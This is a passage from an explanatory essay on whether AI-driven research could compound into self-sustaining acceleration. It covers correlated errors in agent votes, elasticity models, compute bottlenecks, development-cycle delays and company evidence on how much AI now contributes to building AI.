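Language models don't make independent errors, however, because they often learn from similar text. Suppose that each agent has a 75% chance of being right on 70% of the questions, but a shared misconception lowers this to 25% on the other 30%. Each agent's average accuracy is still 60%. A majority vote among 11 agents is now right only about 69% of the time, and adding voters can't raise that above 70%, because most agents will be wrong whenever the misconception applies.

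*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of independent voters that a group with shared errors is worth. If the correlation between any two votes is $\gamma$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 11 voters are equivalent to 5.5 independent voters, and a thousand to about ten. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, so it isn't an exact guide to accuracy.

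Shared errors are common in practice. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models and found that the models often failed on the same cases. In their mathematical model, such errors leave a minimum error rate that extra voters can't remove. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

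At least one of the 15 voters was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable way to recognise right answers would have helped far more than adding another voter. A program that runs code or checks proofs can recognise right answers, which makes repeated attempts much more useful and also makes training on a model's own answers work.

Comparing votes with debates also shows how much of a group's success comes from repetition instead of discussion. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies of agent groups. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single agent averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five 74.7%. The vote also took less computing than the debate, because it used only the answers from before the discussion.

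Across the nine studies, groups scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single agents that either voted over several attempts or had a matched budget. Groups beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated attempts. The studies aren't a random sample. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so the average may make groups look worse than they are.

Discussion can help more when agents have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving each of five agents only part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. After a debate, the group was right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. The agents rarely shared all their evidence. They all ran on a small model with 8 billion weights, and more capable models may share information better.

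### One step or repeated doublings

Some of these gains can multiply. If mixture-of-experts models halve the arithmetic and better handling of failures gives 1.5 times as much useful machine time, the combined gain is a factor of three. That is about 1.6 doublings, or a little over three years of Moore's law. But machines that already spend 88% of their time on useful steps can gain at most another factor of 1.14 by reducing lost time, and halving the arithmetic again would require a new idea.

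Communication methods have improved repeatedly, but they can speed up training only until the data exchanges fit into the time the chips already spend calculating. Reducing the exchanges further saves bandwidth without producing more useful operations. Merging has a similar limit, because a merged model gains nothing more from its copies once it has learned everything they learned.

The case for repeated gains is perhaps strongest for groups of agents. Better models will take on harder tasks, and teams may help with those even after a single agent can handle the old ones. But each gain would apply to a new task rather than multiply the previous gain. If a team is 1.8 times as successful as a single agent on today's financial analysis and 1.8 times as successful on a harder version in two years, its advantage will still be a factor of 1.8.

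None of the four methods enables a network by itself to keep doubling its computing power. That power can keep growing as long as people connect more machines, but the growth comes from making and powering more chips.

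## When improvements compound and when they fade

Most of the gains described so far either happened once or shrank from round to round. Improvements could instead speed each other up, but only if each one multiplies research productivity by more than it multiplies the difficulty of finding the next.

Suppose a company keeps the same chips and staff and has AI systems do research on algorithmic efficiency. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling requires 1.8 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as productive, the time per doubling grows by a factor of 1.8/1.5, or 1.2, so the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months. If each doubling makes research 2.2 times as productive, the factor is about 0.82, and the next two take 9.8 and 8.0 months.

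In the slower case, progress fades but doesn't stop. The company gets about six doublings in ten years, a 64-fold gain. In the faster case, the times add up to a finite total however many doublings there are:

$$12\left(1 + 0.82 + 0.82^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{12}{1 - 1.8/2.2} = 66 \text{ months}$$

The model fits infinitely many doublings into five and a half years, which no real company could do. The 20th doubling would take about eight days, probably less time than it takes to train and test a large model. Efficiency also has a limit, since 86 doublings would shrink a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to about one operation, and the practical limit must come much earlier. If the best possible algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as the first ones, the company reaches them after about 57 months and then stops improving. The model produces infinitely many doublings because it leaves out such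 limits, but progress could still accelerate before reaching them.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express this balance as a condition on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of AI systems. Efficiency affects its own improvement in two ways. Past discoveries directly make the next one easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which speed up research.

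Elasticities multiply along a route. If 1% more efficiency brings 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability makes research 0.8% faster, the route through AI contributes 0.4. The total is

$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose that $\mathcal{E}$ is constant, so that $\dot{A} = kA^{\mathcal{E}}$ for some constant $k$. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

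$$g = \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = kA^{\mathcal{E}-1}$$

- If $\mathcal{E} < 1$, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress fades.
- If $\mathcal{E} = 1$, the growth rate stays the same, and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If $\mathcal{E} > 1$, the growth rate rises with efficiency. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after a time of $1/((\mathcal{E}-1)\,g_0)$, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate.

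Cunningham and colleagues call growth of the last kind self-sustaining acceleration if staff, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. In the invented example, the direct elasticity is 1 − log₂ 1.8, or about 0.15. The route through AI adds log₂ 1.5 (0.58) in the slower case and log₂ 2.2 (1.14) in the faster one. The total is 0.74 in the slower case, which is below the threshold, and 1.29 in the faster one, which is above it.

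Under this condition, fully automating research does not guarantee acceleration, because research may get harder faster than the machines improve. Good's argument omits the premise that this won't happen. Research can also accelerate without full automation if AI's partial help is strong enough. The elasticities can change, so the condition may hold today but not next year.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, published an early model of this kind in 1985. He imagined machines joining the community of computer scientists. In simplified form, let $N$ be the size of that community and $x$ the computing that a dollar buys. A fixed yearly budget adds machine researchers in proportion to $x$, and the community improves $x$ at a percentage rate proportional to its own size:

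$$\frac{dN}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = aN$$

where $R$ is the budget and $a$ is a constant. Combining the two equations shows that $x$ eventually grows with $N^2$. The community's growth is then proportional to the square of its size, which produces an infinite value at a finite date, Solomonoff's "infinity point". His model is more generous than one with fixed hardware, because the budget buys new machines every year. It also assumes that research never gets harder.

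### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, disputed that last assumption in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He argued that recursively self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His main example was science, which builds tools that improve science. The number of researchers has grown exponentially, yet he thought progress had been roughly linear because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, including culture and other people, so a better mind alone would achieve less than one might expect.

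There is good evidence for diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that puts the direct elasticity well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

The record Chollet cites mostly concerns one of the two terms. Better crops don't make agronomists better at research, and the number of scientists grew mainly for reasons other than their discoveries. AI research could differ because AI can do some of the research. But this only shows that acceleration is possible. Computers and instruments have helped scientists for decades without starting a self-sustaining acceleration in science as a whole, so it is reasonable to expect the feedback loop in AI research to be weak until someone measures otherwise.

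### A calibration for 2026

To apply their condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, computing for experiments and computing for running AI assistants into a single quantity, research effort $R$. The condition becomes a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The left-hand factor is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

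The right-hand factor is the effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

The middle factor, the effect of capability on research effort, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15% more productive.

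The observed value seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still uncertain how much AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of $4^{1/16}$ per point, or about 9%, which makes the product of the three factors roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the loop is getting stronger.

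That conclusion is fragile, because each input could be wrong by enough to change it:

- **Growth in efficiency.** One estimate they cite is tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the observed 9%. With sixfold growth, the threshold is also about 9%.
- **Growth in effort.** OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means a lower return and a higher threshold, but nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending.
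- **Productivity.** The fourfold figure is a self-report, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It appeared with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the two halves of the calculation don't quite match. It also describes people's productivity. If labour were a third of research input, making it four times as productive would raise total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.
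- **Trend.** An average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If most of the benefit came from the newest models, the current value is higher than the average.

A rougher check suggests that the loop is weak. If AI's contribution depends on how capable each copy is and how many copies the company runs, the middle factor is the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number for how well capability substitutes for extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for that number from a 2023 study. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. The researchers expect that the actual share is still low, but they have no data on it.

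### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) what would happen if AI replaced human researchers completely. In its analysis, every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The factors for AI's contribution then multiply to 1, so progress accelerates if the return to research, $r$, is above 1.

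Each doubling requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

The table applies this formula to published estimates, most of them by Epoch AI researchers. The changes in the last column are for a case where AI does all the research and a lack of hardware never slows it down.

| Field | Estimated return | Change in time per doubling |
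|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 15% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 18% shorter |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 28% shorter |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (satisfiability) | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

The chess figure comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for estimating returns to research. They warn that such estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable. A basic difficulty is that nobody observes research effort directly. The image-recognition estimate, for example, uses the number of researchers in the field, which misses changes in their average ability or available computing.

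Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is 1 to 4. This is higher than most of the measured values because it allows up to a factor of two for improvements outside training, such as better scaffolds, and up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Both adjustments are judgements. Adjusting for fixed hardware lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take 29% less time, so progress could either fade or accelerate within this range.

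Progress can be fast for a while even as it fades. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI researchers vastly outnumber today's human researchers and achieve the first doubling in a month. With a return of 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer, but the first five still take only about 300 days in total. At the pace of Moore's law, five doublings would take ten years. The scenario depends heavily on the assumption that the first doubling takes a month.

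Counting AI researchers as a single quantity has the odd implication that enough copies of a weak model could replace the best human researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) avoids this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip delivers on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for gains to compound.

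If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let $\sigma$ describe how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. Even with unlimited AI labour, $L$ human researchers can then produce at most

$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If 90% of tasks are automated and tasks cannot substitute for one another ($\sigma = 0$), the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone. It rises to about 370 times with Tadepalli's central value of $\sigma = 0.61$. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, so further capability gains eventually stop helping.

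Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and acceleration requires both to exceed 1. The return for efficiency is the annual growth of efficiency (0.92 in logarithmic units) divided by that of research staff (0.86), or 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45. To allow for uncertainty, he drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published estimates:

| Result | Share of draws |
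|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1 (acceleration) | 49% |
| Only capability is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency is fast enough | 7% |
| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

He cautions that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an acceleration. A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Efficiency's growth rate also has the largest effect on whether acceleration occurs. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

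The capability estimate is a bold extrapolation from measurements by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, of the length of task that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to that length and none beyond it. From 96 benchmark tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. If the length keeps growing at its pace since 2023, more than 90% of the remaining work would be automated every year. Real research is probably harder to automate than that. But even if the estimated capability return is three times too high, the true return would still exceed 1, so efficiency would remain the main uncertainty.

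Cunningham's results are compatible with Tadepalli's, because Cunningham's describe the strength of the loop in 2026, while Tadepalli calculates where it leads as automation advances. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training. If a shortage of computing for either limits research, acceleration is less likely than his simulations suggest.

### Whether fixed computing for experiments stops the loop

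AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to acceleration without new hardware. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson used data on 151 computer-vision models to estimate that research using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science and engineering. They expected this to speed up economic growth, because investors can add machines faster than a country can add scientists. But if the number of machines is fixed, this dependence on equipment holds research back.

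How much it does so depends on whether labour can substitute for computing. Let $K$ be the computing for experiments and $L$ the labour of people and AI systems. A common formula for research effort, here with equal weights, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. Suppose that both start at 1 and labour rises to 100 while computing stays the same. With $\sigma$ = 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could raise it more than twofold. Any $\sigma$ below 1 creates such a ceiling, so the loop through AI eventually stops adding to growth.

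Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using a lot more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

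Whitfill and Wu measured computing in two ways. One version counts operations. The other counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its best models, so if training runs become ten times as large, an experiment costs ten times as many operations. The two versions gave opposite answers:

| Data | $\sigma$, counting operations | $\sigma$, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
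| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. The estimates differ because one uses the price of an operation, which fell, and the other uses the cost of a frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. With $\sigma$ below 1, progress could accelerate only if the direct elasticity were above 1. Human researchers alone would then already have caused an acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

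Neither answer is reliable. The main estimates use 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give similar results, but the estimate of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, so even the version that counts operations doesn't consistently indicate good substitutes.

They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimates of $\sigma$ would not change if that ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The frontier version is especially vulnerable to this error because the assumption makes the number of experiments constant across companies and years, and that number is one of the two inputs whose substitution they wanted to measure.

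The underlying disagreement is about whether better algorithms let researchers run more experiments. Forethought argues that they do, because each experiment needs less computing. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lets researchers repeat last year's tests with a tenth of the computing, the same chips can run ten times as many. But a company may use the gain to build better models on the same chips, and a test at the scale of those models then takes as many operations as before. In their frontier version, Whitfill and Wu assume that only tests at that scale count, so better algorithms never increase their number.

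Small tests may be enough if researchers can predict from them how a large model will behave. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions, but show that they don't change the condition for acceleration unless AI systems keep getting better at making them. A test a thousandth the size of the full run would have to give way to one a ten-thousandth the size, and so on. Evidence that some algorithms show their advantage only at large scale suggests this will be difficult.

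Forethought also expects AI researchers to use computing more carefully, by catching bugs before an experiment starts, choosing the most informative experiments and stopping them early. These savings are plausible but limited, like gains in utilisation. Research could also shift towards prompts and scaffolds, which need little computing to test, but their benefits are probably limited while the model's weights stay fixed.

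The replies make a complete halt less likely than Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate suggests, but they don't show that labour can replace computing indefinitely. Forethought itself cut its expected return from 1–4 to 0.5–2, and in the lower part of the new range, improvements would fade instead of accelerating.

Revenue could remove the bottleneck, because more capable AI earns money that pays for chips, experiments and data, which in turn produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the core loop and could make progress accelerate when better algorithms alone would not. But these loops depend partly on buying hardware, so they are weak evidence that learning systems can replace better chips.

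### Delays and rising difficulty

Even a strong loop takes time to complete. Researchers have to turn an improvement into a trained and tested successor before it can help with the next one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{h}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives development, and $h$ (Burtsev's $\sigma$) is how quickly further progress gets harder. For example, if human reviewers can check only half of what AI systems propose, $\chi$ may be no more than 0.5. A small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle when $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

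Rapid progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because the formula doesn't include baseline research speed. A company that hires more people and buys more chips may progress quickly even with $\mathcal{R}$ below 1, and one with $\mathcal{R}$ slightly above 1 may not visibly accelerate at first.

The length of the development cycle, $\tau$, limits how fast amplification can go. However quickly research proceeds, the extra gain grows at a rate of at most

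$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

With $\mathcal{R}$ = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, doubling takes at least 23 months. Halving the cycle halves that time, but adding researchers doesn't reduce it unless they shorten the cycle.

Better algorithms could shorten the cycle by speeding up training. In Forethought's example, developers use a 30-fold efficiency gain to increase effective scale tenfold and cut the training run to a third of its length. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent one. That is plausible if training is the slowest step, but less so if the delay comes from human review or tests that take a fixed time.

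A minimum cycle length considerably changes the fast case in the invented example. Suppose no doubling can take less than two months. The first nine doublings, which take about 55 months, are unaffected. After that, progress stops accelerating and continues at one doubling every two months, which is still a 64-fold gain every year until some other limit applies.

Rising difficulty can end an acceleration altogether. Burtsev illustrates this with a research approach that has a maximum capability $X$. As current capability $x$ approaches it, difficulty rises as

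$$h = \frac{\beta}{X - x}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. If $X$ = 1, $\beta$ = 2 and the realised gain $\chi a$ stays at 4, then $\mathcal{R}$ starts at 2 and falls to 1 when capability is halfway to the maximum. Beyond that point each improvement contributes less to later ones. A new approach with a higher maximum could restart the process, but the model can't predict whether anyone will find one. Burtsev chose such values to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

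Several laboratories can also sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and an advance at either one also produces an effect of 0.4 at the other. The combined number is 1.1, so improvements that would die out within one laboratory grow as they pass back and forth. This is the best theoretical case that networks can make improvements compound, but it requires a continuing supply of improvements that transfer, and the model doesn't explain where they come from.

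AI may also speed up only part of the work, in which case Amdahl's law limits the total gain. Suppose a system has two necessary processes that need the same amount of computing at first, and AI improves only one. At the start, a 1% gain in that process raises total efficiency by 0.5%, but after a tenfold gain, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a program run faster, and less with new architectures, which require expensive training runs to test.

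An experiment by METR gives some evidence of this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost an estimated $2,500 in labour. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and better models may get further before they level off.

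## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Only the companies that build the leading models can measure how much faster their research goes with AI than it would without. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nearly all the public evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases and isn't good enough to measure or forecast the trend. The companies publish figures on how much of their code AI writes, how much of their research it leads, the length of the tasks it can finish and how fast the laboratory as a whole moves. The overall pace bears most directly on whether gains compound, but it is the hardest to measure.

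### Code

By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. That count covers production code, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because automatic code generators, not people, produced some of the code not credited to Claude.

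The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. Generated code and gaps in the tracking may explain why the remainder is so large. Engineers may well type far less than they used to, but Claude's share can't show that by itself, because it also rises when Claude adds code that nobody would otherwise have written.

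Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it would be wrong to count them as four years saved.

More code also doesn't mean proportionately more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose findings appear in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Taking the largest gain in activity, a factor of 2.8 became a factor of 1.3. The elasticity of releases with respect to coding is then

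$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 2.8} \approx 0.25$$

so 10% more coding went with roughly 2.5% more releases. A software release isn't a trained model, and a laboratory may convert code into progress at a different rate. But the reason for the loss probably applies to both. Someone has to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it together with everything else, and faster typing helps little with any of that.

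Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It now has Claude review every proposed change as well. When Anthropic ran this tool on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The tool helps reviewers, but people still have to find most such bugs.

### Research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The shares below come from Anthropic's figures for August, and the third was calculated from them by subtraction.

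| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

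In February, the share at the "leads" level was below 1%. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But "leads" and "drives" suggest more autonomy than the definition supports, because at AL4 a person still chooses the task, writes the prompt and supervises the work.

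The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. Suppose "most of a task" means more than half, and Claude could do 45% of a typical task on its own in February and 55% in August. Much of the work would then pass the halfway mark within six months, although Claude's share of a typical task had risen by only ten percentage points. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists.

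Even if Claude does lead 26% of the work, that needn't make research much faster. If that share took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The work on which Claude collaborates presumably goes faster too, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use agents rather than rating who leads. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Until June, agents' total running time had been lower than total human working time. The measure counts running time regardless of what the agents achieve, so one agent running for 24 hours counts as three workdays, and the ratio does not mean that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues. The paper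 also counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

Spending on agents rose even faster. By mid-August, the median researcher (ranked by agent use) was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that most of the increase came within a few weeks after late July, and guessed that this was when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, better models lead researchers to hand over more work to agents, which the feedback loop requires. But spending doesn't measure research progress, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the extra spending produced.

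OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available computing grew a lot over the same period, so the agents can't account for all of the increase. The agents' output was mostly code in January, and has since broadened to include technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning is still a minimal share.

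*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that are less open to interpretation. One is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on machines rather than people. If AI replaces researchers, a laboratory should spend relatively more on running AI and less on salaries. But the capital share also rises when a company buys more chips for training. Separating the computing that runs AI researchers from all other computing would help, but Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on this and found none.

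### The length of task an agent can finish

An agent that finishes longer tasks needs fewer instructions, so task length is better evidence than lines of code of whether AI could take over research. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic lists four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon grew 180-fold in about two years, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.2 months. Anthropic gives a somewhat slower general trend of one doubling every four months. The earlier trend was a doubling every seven months.

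The shift from seven months to four is a real acceleration in the measure, but it doesn't show the cause. More computing and new training methods could produce it even if AI did none of the research. The tasks also mostly involve software and have clear goals, and METR is running out of hard ones. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tests can measure.

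OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The amount of direction the agents need is therefore as important as the length of the tasks. Between January and July, the agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents that need this much help can still save a lot of time, but they have to be supervised by someone who understands the task well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

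The success rates come from an AI classifier, and OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome the classifier can't determine. For example, if 45 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 15 clearly fail and 40 are unclear, the reported rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Anthropic also uses an AI, a Claude model, to judge sessions, and reports a 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the rate depends partly on their judgement about what an agent can handle.

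Two experiments on open-ended research had very different results. In Anthropic's experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

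In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions without a clear target. The questions came from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the original authors judged the results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both pieces of work. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

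Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But because the papers were unpublished, the models couldn't have read the answers during training, and the judges knew the subject better than almost anyone. The contrast with Anthropic's experiment fits the usual pattern, in which agents do best when a program can score each attempt, as in Anthropic's training-code task. Without a score, they have to judge for themselves whether a result means anything. Cunningham and colleagues note a similar split in recent system cards (the reports companies publish with new models), where models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours on optimisation problems but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

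Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

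The improvement between models is informative, but Anthropic itself says the 64% isn't a comparison of Claude with researchers. The researcher had made a poor choice at each of these moments, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of being better. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. How Claude would do over a whole project depends on how often researchers choose poorly, which Anthropic doesn't report.

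### The pace of the whole laboratory

The most important measure is how much faster a laboratory improves its models with AI than it would without it. This can only be estimated, because nobody can observe the same laboratory working without AI.

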